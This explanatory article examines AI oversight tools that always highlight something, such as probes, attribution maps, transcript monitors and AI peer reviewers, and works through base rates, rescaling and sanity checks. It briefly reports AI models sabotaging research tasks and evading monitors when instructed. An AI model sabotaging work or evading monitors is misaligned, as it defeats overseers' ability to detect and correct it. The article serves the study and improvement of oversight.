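# AI oversight tools that always highlight something and cannot report that nothing matters

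## What does it mean for an oversight tool to be unable to report nothing?

An oversight tool is software that selects, scores, explains or criticises an AI system's behaviour for an overseer, the person or second AI system that checks that behaviour. Developers, outside auditors and government evaluators use these tools because there is far more to check than anyone can read. An AI agent working on a long task leaves a transcript, a log of its messages and actions, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studies transcripts to find out why agents fail and whether they have misreported their progress or left out something important. It helped build Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, an open-source program that scans transcripts for refusals, misconfigured test environments and signs that a model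 knew it was being tested.

An oversight tool usually has nothing serious to find. A case, such as a transcript or a scientific paper, is a null case if it contains nothing of the kind the tool is meant to find. The correct output is then a null result, a report that the tool found nothing worth showing. Some tools cannot produce a null result for any input. They display whatever stands out most within the case, and something always stands out if the case contains any variation.

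### Colours, features and faults

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) presents an interface that colours each token of a conversation by how strongly it points to deception, high stakes or sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user against the facts. The colours come from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activation, which is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer while processing an input. In one screenshot, a user asks about quitting a job, the assistant agrees enthusiastically, and the red is concentrated on the words "Yes, of course". The interface centres the colours on the average of the tokens it has scored, and shows the raw score only when the reader hovers over a token. Even in a perfectly candid reply, some tokens would score above that reply's average and turn at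 least faintly red. Attribution maps, which colour parts of an input by their estimated influence on a model's output, look much the same on screen.

Other tools list the concepts that are active inside a model. Google's PAIR research group explains a common method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Training rewards it for rebuilding accurately and using few non-zero numbers. Another program gives each position in the list a verbal label, and the overseer reads the labels of the active positions. Because the network has to rebuild the activation for any input, a soup recipe produces active positions just as a plan for fraud does. Transluce, an AI research organisation, trains Predictive Concept Decoders, which it describes on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*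 page as turning a model's internal states into short lists of readable concepts.

AI reviewers read a piece of work and list its faults. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) benchmarks such systems on real scientific papers and includes a test on clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. One system, SKEPTHICAL, raised 106 flags on the astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. A panel judged only 2.8% of them clearly false. A clean paper can still have faults, so a long list of remarks may be accurate. But if sound papers get seven remarks on average, an editor cannot tell from the presence of remarks which paper has a fault serious enough to stop it.

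### Relative and absolute signals

A relative signal is a score that shows only how an item compares with the other items in the same case. An absolute signal is a score on a fixed scale that means the same thing in every case. A tool can start with absolute signals and discard them just before it draws the screen.

Suppose a tool gives three passages in each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and suppose these scores are absolute. Before colouring, the tool rescales each transcript so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

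rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The middle passage's value in transcript A below becomes (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.5. The middle passage's value in transcript B becomes (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), which is also 0.5.

| Transcript | Suspicion scores | Scores after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| B | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
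| C | 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

All three transcripts look identical on screen. The reader of A sees a bright passage, although nothing in A deserves a second look. Every passage in C is alarming, but its reader sees the one that scored 0.91 as blank. The formula assigns a 1 to at least one passage in every transcript unless all the scores are equal, in which case it divides by zero.

Other rescaling and selection steps also lose information. Subtracting the average, as Bajwa and Poesio do, loses less because it preserves the gaps between scores. A would look paler than B as long as the colour scale stayed fixed, but A and C would still look the same.

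A tool that keeps the absolute signal can highlight nothing. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that gives every token a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the model is more likely to have made something up. If a developer sets a cut-off and no token reaches it, the detector flags nothing. Such a score is absolute only if 0.5 means the same likelihood of error in a legal brief as in a chat about football, and only testing can show whether it does.

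### Three separate faults

The example of the rescaled transcripts runs together three faults that a designer would have to repair separately.

An oversight tool can be unable to report nothing because it has no way to return an empty answer. A display that always lists the five strongest features has this fault, and so does a reviewer whose instructions demand three weaknesses. The display can still have the fault when it prints accurate raw scores beside the five features. Adding a zero to the scale can be enough to fix it. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI re-ran 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex, its coding agent. An AI monitor graded the model's final turn in each task for misaligned behaviour, from severity 0 to severity 4. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks and a 3 on 34 tasks, which leaves about 86% with no flag. An empty answer differs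 from abstention, which is a tool's refusal to answer because its evidence is too weak. A monitor that received only half a transcript should abstain, because a grade of 0 would also be a claim about the half it did not receive.

A tool may also discard the size of the signal, as the rescaling does to A and B. This can happen even in software that can show an empty screen. For example, a tool that hides every passage with a rescaled score below 0.8 would still highlight one passage in A. Bajwa and Poesio's interface is a partial case because it keeps the size but shows it only when the user hovers.

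The remaining fault is the lack of a reference distribution, the spread of scores that the tool gives to known null cases. Without one, a developer can keep the raw score, print it and set a cut-off, but still not know whether 0.3 is high. If harmless transcripts routinely score 0.3, that score is no reason to look. Axelsson (1999) raised this problem for software that watches computer systems for intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that one needs a very well-founded idea of normal behaviour to judge a detector of abnormal behaviour. At the time, Axelsson knew of only one evaluation that had tried to establish one.

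The usual measure of a detector's quality does not show whether it can report nothing. Bajwa and Poesio score their probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the behaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. As they point out, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their absolute values. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. They also warn that no single threshold carries over from one type of probe to another, or from data like the training set to data unlike it.

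A tool that must always highlight something fails differently from a sound detector that makes occasional mistakes. Every useful detector produces some false alarms, which are highlights or fault reports where there is nothing to find, and some misses, which are real problems that the tool or the overseer lets through. If a detector is well calibrated, its scores match frequencies, so about nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 contain a problem, and the rest are false alarms that the score already accounts for. Developers can count false alarms on known null cases and raise the cut-off if there are too many, although the detector will then miss more problems. Moving the cut-off doesn't help with a tool that must highlight something, because the tool marks every null case wherever the cut-off is set.

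### How rare problems swamp good detectors

Even if a detector has none of the three faults, most of its flags can be wrong when the base rate, the share of all cases that contain a real problem, is low. The detection rate is the share of those real problems that a tool or person catches.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A selective tool catches 9 of the 10, a detection rate of 90%, and wrongly flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or 5%. A tool that must highlight something in every transcript does so in all 10,000.

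| Tool | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 9 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | about 1.8% |
| Highlights every transcript | 10 of 10 | 9,990 of 9,990 | at most 0.1% |

The 0.1% is an upper limit because the highlight in a harmful transcript may fall on the wrong passage. The selective tool is useful even at 1.8%, because it cuts the reading from 10,000 transcripts to about 509 while missing one harmful transcript. With the other tool, a reviewer still has to read all 10,000.

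*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, applies the general formula. With base rate p, detection rate t and false-alarm rate f (the share of null cases that the tool flags), the share of flags that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The same relation is easier to see in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a transcript is harmful are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies these odds by t/f, here 0.90/0.05 = 18, which makes them 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8%. For the tool that highlights everything, t and f are both 1, so a flag multiplies the odds by 1 and gives no information about whether the transcript is harmful.

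Published false-alarm figures may not be comparable with f, because their denominators vary. The 2.8% for SKEPTHICAL is a share of the flags it raised, whereas f is a share of the null cases. A reviewer that commented on every clean paper would have an f of 100%, even if a panel would call few of its comments false.

Axelsson's calculation concerned a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. The detection rate had a much smaller effect. At the stricter false-alarm rate, lowering detection from 100% to 70% reduced the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58%.

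Recent tests of AI checkers show the same pattern. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines language models that look for faulty citations in papers. If 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the bad citations, but fewer than 3% of their flags are right because they also flag many good ones. The checkers rank in the same order at any base rate, but the ranking doesn't show whether even the best one is worth using.

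A test set with many planted problems can hide this. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people audited 55 sabotaged research assignments and 49 benign ones. Counting a credence of at least 50% as a flag, they flagged 30 sabotaged assignments and 17 benign ones, so nearly two thirds of their flags were right. If only 1% of assignments were sabotaged, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 55 correct flags and 3,435 wrong ones in 10,000 assignments, so 1.6% of flags would be right. This assumes auditors would behave the same way if they knew sabotage was rare, and they might well not. Thresholds of 30% or 70% would not have helped, since auditors would have flagged 45 sabotaged and 36 benign assignments at 30%, and 12 and 10 at 70%.

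A probe's flags can become much less reliable when the data change. On held-out text that resembled its training data, Bajwa and Poesio's best probe for high-stakes conversations caught 94.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a different set of real conversations, it caught 7.3%. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, about 9% of the probe's flags would be right on data like the first set and under 1% on data like the second.

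The base rate of one in a thousand is in the range of what developers now report. OpenAI's monitor gave GPT-6 Astra a severity of 3 on 34 tasks, or 0.063% of the total, and gave the older GPT-5.6 Sol 73 such flags, or 0.135%. The true base rate could be higher or lower, because flags include false alarms and leave out misses. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade its monitors on sabotage tasks when told to try. Severity 4 is for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. Every severity-4 flag so far has been a false alarm or has come from a synthetic test of the monitor. Such a test is a positive control, a known problem that someone plants to see whether a tool or person would find it. This record alone does not make the monitor a bad one, since a decent detector of something extremely rare would have the same record.

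A tool that always highlights something does little harm when the overseer already knows there is something to find. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, and Transluce used its analysis tool Docent to investigate why. It found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases, compared with 29% for the older one. Transluce already knew that the scores differed, so a tool that had to name the most likely cause suited the question. The same kind of output becomes a problem when an overseer treats it as an answer to whether anything is wrong.

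### Two opposite responses

The effect of repeated empty highlights on oversight depends on the reader. Some readers may develop alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts as the number of alerts and the share of false ones grow. Others may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself.

Fatigue leads readers to give a highlight too little weight, while automation bias leads them to give it too much. A tired reader skips the 9 real cases along with the 500 false ones. Axelsson believed, without an experiment to support it, that security officers would soon learn to ignore every alarm if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. A trusting reader opens transcript A, sees the highlighted passage and concludes that the model did something wrong. If a designer makes the highlights more prominent so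 that tired readers pay attention to them, trusting readers may make this mistake more often.

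## Which design steps turn weak signals into highlights?

Before displaying a model's score, the software may rescale it, turn it into a share of a total, compare it with other scores in the same case and give it a colour. A useful test of any of these steps is to check how much the scores could change without changing the display.

### Rescaling and shares

The simplest step divides every score by the largest one in the case, ignoring signs:

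displayed score = score / largest absolute score

Dividing scores by the largest absolute value among them turns 0.002, −0.001 and 0.0005 into 1, −0.5 and 0.25. Scores of 200, −100 and 50 become the same three numbers, because the division keeps ratios and signs but removes the original size.

Softmax turns scores into positive shares that sum to one:

share of item i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all items)

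Softmax can turn a weak signal into a highlight because it converts scores into shares of a total using only the differences between them. Suppose a tool scores four passages by the log-odds that each is deceptive, and they get −8, −8, −8 and −7. The last passage has about a 0.09% probability of being deceptive, but softmax gives it 47.5% of the total and the others 17.5% each. If the scores were 7, 7, 7 and 8, every passage would almost certainly be deceptive, but the shares would be the same, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The shares also depend on the number of passages. A passage that scores 5 points above all the others gets 94% of the total among 10 passages and 13% among 1,000.

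Softmax also appears inside probes, which score every token and then combine those scores into one result for the whole conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to combine them, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score and averages that give some tokens more weight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that softmax weighting made one common type of probe trigger too often on long inputs. It proposes MultiMax instead, which takes the highest token score from each of the probe's parallel scorers and adds them up. A softmax inside a detector does not force a flag, since a weighted average of low scores is still low. The problem arises when a tool displays the softmax weights themselves, because they add up to 100% even when nothing in the input matters.

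### Fixed numbers and fixed fractions

A top-k list shows the k highest scores, however low they are. The explanation library documented in for-sight-ai's *Visualizations* lists ten concepts by default. It also rescales the strength of token attributions unless the user turns this off. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of language models, offers a search over 50 million features and vectors that returns the "top matches" for a text, and any text has a closest match, even if that match is weak.

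The fixed number can also be set earlier, in the network that produces the features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare versions of such networks. In TopK, developers set the number of active features per token, so a dull token gets as many as an alarming one. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so a dull token can have fewer.

A percentile cut-off highlights a fixed fraction of each input, even when every signal is weak. A tool that highlights tokens scoring above the 95th percentile of each transcript highlights 50 tokens in every 1,000-token transcript. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes an image mask that by default dims pixels at or below the 50th percentile of influence and leaves the rest undimmed, however weak their influence.

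Attribution graphs use a less obvious version of the same idea. They trace which features inside a model contributed to its next token, and through which other features. A raw graph is far too dense to read, so the method that Anthropic's interpretability researchers published on the Transformer Circuits Thread prunes it. The algorithm rescales the influences flowing into each node so that they sum to one, ranks the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output, and keeps the top-ranked nodes that together carry about 80% of the total. It then prunes the connections between those nodes the same way, with a threshold of about 98%. If four nodes have influences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the algorithm keeps the first two, because a third would take the running total from 70% to 90%. It would keep the same two if every influence were a thousand times smaller, because the cutoff is a share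 of the total.

The researchers call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues present an open-source version that lets users choose how much influence to keep. The Python package on PyPI defaults to 0.8 and 0.98.

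Some anomaly detectors require the user to specify in advance what fraction of the data is anomalous. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points that are isolated after few splits as unusual. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the "contamination" setting gives the proportion of outliers and determines the threshold for flagging a point. With a setting of 0.05, a forest fitted to 1,000 harmless transcripts will flag about 50 of them. The default, "auto", avoids this by using a threshold from the original paper on the method.

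The harm from the 5% setting depends on what data the developer fits the detector to. Refitting it on every new batch guarantees that it will flag about 5% of each batch, whatever the batch contains. The developer can instead fit it once to known null cases, which serve as a rough reference distribution, and then apply it to new transcripts. The 5% then estimates the false-alarm rate, and a quiet batch can produce no flags.

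Clustering has a similar problem. K-means, a standard method, divides data into k groups so that each point is as close as possible to the centre of its group. The user picks k, and the algorithm returns k groups even if the data form a single blob. If a user asks for two groups from 1,000 scores that follow one bell curve, k-means will split them near the middle. The split will account for about 64% of the variance, which can be mistaken for evidence of two real groups. If a language model then names the groups "evasive" and "direct", an overseer sees two kinds of behaviour where there is one. Some other clustering methods, such as DBSCAN, can label every point as noise and return no clusters.

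| Step | Change to the scores that the display cannot show | Output for a null case |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the largest | Multiplying all by one positive number | At least one item at full strength |
| Softmax | Adding one number to all | Shares that sum to 100% |
| Top-k list | Any change that keeps the order | k items |
| Percentile cut-off within the case | Any change that keeps the order | The same fraction as in any other case |
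| Keeping 80% of total influence | Multiplying all by one positive number | Enough items to approach 80% |
| K-means | Multiplying all by one positive number, or adding one number to all | k groups |

The table assumes some variation in the scores, which noise almost always supplies.

### The largest of many meaningless scores

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 tokens, none of which matters, and highlights the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all n scores do is Φ(x)^n. For n = 1,000, this gives an expected highest score of about 3.24. A single score has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of being that high, so an overseer who treats the highest-scoring token as if it were the only one measured will think it remarkable.

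| Tokens | Expected largest score | Chance that at least one score exceeds 3 | Expected number above a 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 99.9% | 500 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | over 99.9% | 5,000 |

The strongest meaningless highlight looks more striking in a longer transcript. An absolute scale does not solve this on its own, because a tool with a fixed cut-off of 3 would raise a false alarm on about one in eight harmless replies of 100 tokens and on practically every harmless transcript of 10,000 tokens. The cut-off has to take the number of scores into account, as statistical corrections for multiple comparisons do.

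A fixed cut-off still has one advantage over a percentile within the case, because an overseer can learn something from the number of highlights. The 5% cut-off in the table is a fixed score, 1.645, that a null token exceeds 5% of the time. In a null transcript of 1,000 tokens, it marks about 50. If 200 of the tokens were harmful and all scored above the cut-off, it would mark those 200 and about 40 of the other 800. An overseer who expects about 50 highlights would notice 240. A percentile rule that marks the top 5% of tokens would mark 50 in both transcripts.

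In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so 1,000 tokens behave like a smaller number of independent draws, and the largest score is less extreme. Many real scores also have more outliers than a bell curve, which makes the largest score more extreme. The exact figures therefore differ from tool to tool, but the largest score still tends to rise with the length of the text unless it has reached an upper limit.

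*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* argues for MultiMax, which takes a maximum, because averaging dilutes the signal when the harmful content is a small part of a long input. That is a good reason, but a maximum also gives noise more chances to produce a high score as the input grows. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* introduced a compromise, which is to average the scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. If the noise in each token's score is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten scores has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The largest of 1,000 such averages would then be around 1, compared with 3.2 for single scores, so a harmful passage that raised ten tokens in a row by 2 would stand out. However, a single token with a score of 5 adds only 0.5 to its window's average and may be missed.

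### Attributions that add up

Some attribution methods score inputs on an absolute scale. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls these methods "complete" because the scores of all parts of the input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for a baseline, such as a grey image or a text with its words hidden. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete.

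Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and tracks how strongly the output responds to each part on the way:

score of part i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line

F is the model's output, x is the real input, and b is the baseline. At every point on the line from b to x, the change in F is the sum of the changes due to each part of the input. Adding these changes along the whole line therefore gives F(x) − F(b).

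Shapley values have the same total but are calculated differently. The tool adds the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part changes the output. Suppose a model outputs 0 for an empty text, 1 for word A alone, 2 for word B alone and 5 for both. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its score is 2. B adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its score is 3. The scores sum to 5, the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty text.

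The *text plot* page in the documentation for SHAP, a popular library that estimates Shapley values, gives a real example of a model that rates a film review as positive or negative. The model outputs the log-odds of "positive". The baseline is −2.17, a probability of about 10%, and the output for the full review is 3.63, about 97%. The words that raise the output, led by "But" and "lovable", contribute 12.15 in total, and the words that lower it contribute −6.35. Together they add up to 5.80, the difference between the baseline and the output for the full review.

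With numbers like these, a display could show that nothing much happened. If the output had moved by 0.01, the scores would sum to 0.01. But a sum near zero does not mean that every score is small. Compare three inputs with two parts each:

| Scores | Sum | Sum ignoring signs | After dividing by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and −0.001 | 0 | 0.002 | 1 and −1 |
| 4 and −4 | 0 | 8 | 1 and −1 |
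| 4 and −3.9 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 1 and −0.975 |

Neither part of the first input had any real effect. The second input contains two strong influences that happen to cancel, and an overseer might badly want to know about them, for example if one passage pushes a model towards refusing a harmful request and another pushes it towards complying. The sum and the rescaled colours are the same for both inputs. A display that reports an empty result based on the sum alone would hide the influences in the second input, so it also needs the sum that ignores signs.

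If the attributions sum to zero, the model treats the input like the baseline, but the baseline may itself be bad. *Saliency Maps* warns that the choice of baseline has a big effect on the explanation. In SHAP's examples, the baseline varies between reviews, from about 10% positive for one to about 33% for another.

Some attribution methods discard the scale of their scores before the map is displayed. The standard version of Grad-CAM, a common method for images, sets the negative values in its map to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. *Saliency Maps* applies it to a photo of a dog behind a book, which the model labels "greyhound" with a probability of only 35%. The map highlights the area of the book, not the dog, and its colours don't show that the model was unsure.

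### What current libraries draw for a null case

A reader can work out from documentation and source code how a display would look if the largest score in a case were 0.001 on a scale where 1 is a strong effect. Three displays in Captum, Meta's open-source explanation library, handle such a case differently. *Visualizing Results* describes the heat maps of Zennit, another library.

| Display | What sets the colour scale | Strongest item in the null case | Where the reader can see the 0.001 |
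|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, image heat map | A value near the map's maximum | Full colour | Nowhere |
| Captum, text view | Fixed, from −1 to 1 | White | Not shown, and not needed |
| Captum, language model token plot | Largest absolute score | Full colour | Printed in the cell |
| SHAP, text plot of one text | Largest absolute score | Full colour | By clicking on the token |
| Zennit, default heat map | The map's minimum and maximum | Full colour | Nowhere |

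Captum's image heat map adds up the absolute scores from smallest to largest, then divides every score by the one at which the running total reaches 98%. Any value above that score gets full colour. This keeps a few extreme pixels from washing out the rest, but it also gives at least one pixel full colour unless the whole map is exactly zero. If the dividing value is below 0.00001, Captum warns that the result "may be misleading" and draws the map at full strength anyway. The warning goes to whoever runs the code, so an overseer who receives only the picture won't see it. The colour bar is off by default, and turning it on doesn't help much because it shows the rescaled values.

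The text view in the same file leaves a null case blank. It shades positive scores green and negative scores red on a fixed scale, and rounding turns any positive score below 0.02 white. But scores of 1 and 5 look the same, and the view relies on the developer not to rescale the scores before passing them in. Treescope's *text_on_color*, a text-colouring function in another library, also has a fixed default maximum of 1.

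Captum's token plot for language models scales its colours to the largest score, but it also prints the raw score in every cell to four decimal places and includes a colour bar in the original units. A careful reader can see that the dark blue cell contains only 0.0010, but someone who glances at the colours will think the signal is strong. A score below 0.00005 would print as 0.0000, even in a cell that could still have full colour.

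Zennit's default colour scale can tint pixels that had no influence. It maps the lowest score to blue, the highest to red and the midpoint to white. If scores run from −0.5 to 1, a score of zero sits a third of the way up the scale and looks pale blue. The documentation recommends a symmetric option that keeps zero white, but that option still scales each image to its own largest value. Users can set fixed limits by hand in both Zennit and SHAP.

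SHAP also partly preserves differences in score size when a user plots several texts together, because the texts share one colour range. In the documentation's example with three film reviews, the strongest score in the first review is 1.31 and the strongest in the whole set is 2.17, so the first review's most influential passage appears at about 60% of full colour, instead of the 100% it would have if plotted alone. This works only if the set contains a strong score. If three null cases were plotted together, one of them would still have a fully coloured token.

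### When a ranking is all the overseer needs

Relative displays are useful when a team can read only some of its transcripts. Suppose it has time for 100 of 10,000, and 10 of the 10,000 are harmful. Reading 100 at random would find 0.1 harmful transcripts on average. If a tool ranks the transcripts and 8 of the harmful ones are in its top 100, the team finds 8. A well-calibrated probability beside each transcript would be useful, but the team would still read the same 100. Reading the 92 harmless ones takes only time the team had already set aside.

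Attribution graphs have a similar justification. Researchers can't read an unpruned graph, which has hundreds of times more connections, so the pruning algorithm has to choose what to show them. There is also evidence that the choice is sensible. When Anthropic's researchers switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts, the measured effect on later features had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. And since a model always produces some next token, there are always features that contributed most to it. But a feature's place in the graph doesn't show whether it is a sign of deception.

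This defence holds only if the tool ranks the cases that compete for attention against each other. If it divides the scores in each transcript by that transcript's maximum, all 10,000 transcripts tie with a top score of 1. A ranking of passages within one transcript shows a reader where to start, which is useful only once someone has decided to open that transcript.

A ranking also doesn't determine how many transcripts the team should read. If the team reads the top 100 each week, it reads 100 harmless transcripts in a week with no harmful ones. In a week with 500 harmful transcripts, it finds at most 100 and misses at least 400. The list looks the same in both weeks.

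The team can tell the two weeks apart only by reading the transcripts and judging how deceptive they are, because the ranking has no absolute measure. The defence therefore holds when someone was going to inspect the top items anyway and is free to conclude that they are all fine. It fails when the reader treats the top item as a finding, as when a manager sees a dashboard of the week's "most deceptive" transcripts, or a second AI system summarises the list without reading the transcripts. In the example above, 92 of the 100 entries on that dashboard would be harmless.

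## Do explanation tools find patterns in networks that have learned nothing?

Even a display that preserves the size of every score is useless if the scores have little to do with the model. Researchers check for this by replacing a trained network's weights, the numbers it acquired during training, with random ones and running the whole analysis again. The random network has learned nothing, so if the tool explains it as convincingly as it explains the trained network, a convincing explanation from that tool is not evidence of anything that training produced.

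In another version of the test, researchers shuffle the labels, so a photo of a dog may be labelled "teapot", and then train the network as usual. A large network can memorise these labels, but the images and labels have no connection for a tool to explain.

### Attribution maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied both versions to attribution maps of images. They randomised the weights of an image classifier block by block, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks got over 95% of the training labels right, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

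Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Plain gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights did. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces similar pictures. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their corrected version, the maps still did not depend on the later layers.

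For integrated gradients, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the comparison included the signs of the scores, but it stayed high if the signs were ignored. The outline of a bird remained visible in the unsigned map after several blocks had been randomized. The method multiplies the network's response by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image is visible in the map whatever the response is. Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, which they note hides the meaningful total of the scores.

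Sixt and colleagues explained why a family of methods that pass scores back from the output one layer at a time fails. Under one common rule, each neuron's score goes to the neurons below in proportion to their positive contributions. Passing scores through a layer then amounts to multiplying them by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Rescaling the map for display removes the multiple, so the map looks nearly the same whatever the starting scores were.

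Two neurons per layer are enough to show the effect. Suppose the rule passes two thirds of each neuron's score to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. The explanation of "cat" starts with the whole score on the left neuron, and the explanation of "dog" starts with the whole score on the right neuron.

| Layers passed | "Cat": left, right | "Dog": left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
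| 1 | 67%, 33% | 33%, 67% |
| 3 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 5 | 50.2%, 49.8% | 49.8%, 50.2% |

Real networks behave the same way. Sixt and colleagues used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular method of this type, to explain two different answers for one image, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The absolute differences between the two rescaled maps summed to 0.000371. Of the eight methods with modified backpropagation rules they tested, only DeepLIFT passed. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative scores influence each other, and when the researchers removed this mixing, it converged like the others.

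The proof doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, which fails for a different reason. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) covers it with a theory that makes milder assumptions. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and methods that treat the model as a black box, such as SHAP, don't have the convergence problem.

New explanation methods can still produce nearly the same maps after part of a network is randomized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one such method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three feed-forward layers of a classifier were randomized. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports a better result for integrated gradients on a weather model. It compared the trained network's maps with those of five random networks, and also compared the random networks' maps with each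 other to measure how similar maps are merely because the networks share an input and an architecture. The trained network's maps were always less similar to the random networks' maps than those were to each other, so training had changed the maps.

### Highlights on parts that cannot matter

Running a tool on a network with random weights tests whether its map depends on the model, but not whether the map highlights the right place. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a test that partly checks the location. They arranged four images in a two-by-two grid, passed each through the network separately and gave each its own classification output. The other three images cannot influence the output for the top-left image, so any attribution a tool gives them when explaining that output is an error.

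The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter:

score = positive attribution in the correct image / positive attribution in all four

A perfect map scores 1, and an evenly coloured one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues put images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight anything of that class.

Grad-CAM, which had passed the 2018 test, highlighted both images. It averages gradients over the whole grid before using them, so it cannot tell which image mattered. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and watches the output, also did badly, because it gives equal credit to all pixels that were visible together. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, scored almost perfectly, because the gradient from a disconnected image is exactly zero. Sliding a patch across the grid and recording the change in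 output also worked well, because covering a disconnected image does not change the output.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau found the same fault in most methods related to Grad-CAM (*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, 2024). They trained a classifier that could not use the lower part of its images, and the methods' maps still gave positive scores to that part. A developer who ran only one of the two tests could approve a method that fails the other.

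### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance even though the signal was meaningless.

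*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a version of BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages varied, and tested whether each direction correlated with the sentiment of the review. They coloured every direction with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The resulting grid appears to show where the model represents sentiment. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the correlations to survive that correction.

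They also trained a probe on the random activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This result would remain after a correction for multiple comparisons, because a random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers. "Awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations, so the probe can learn which pattern goes with which label even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

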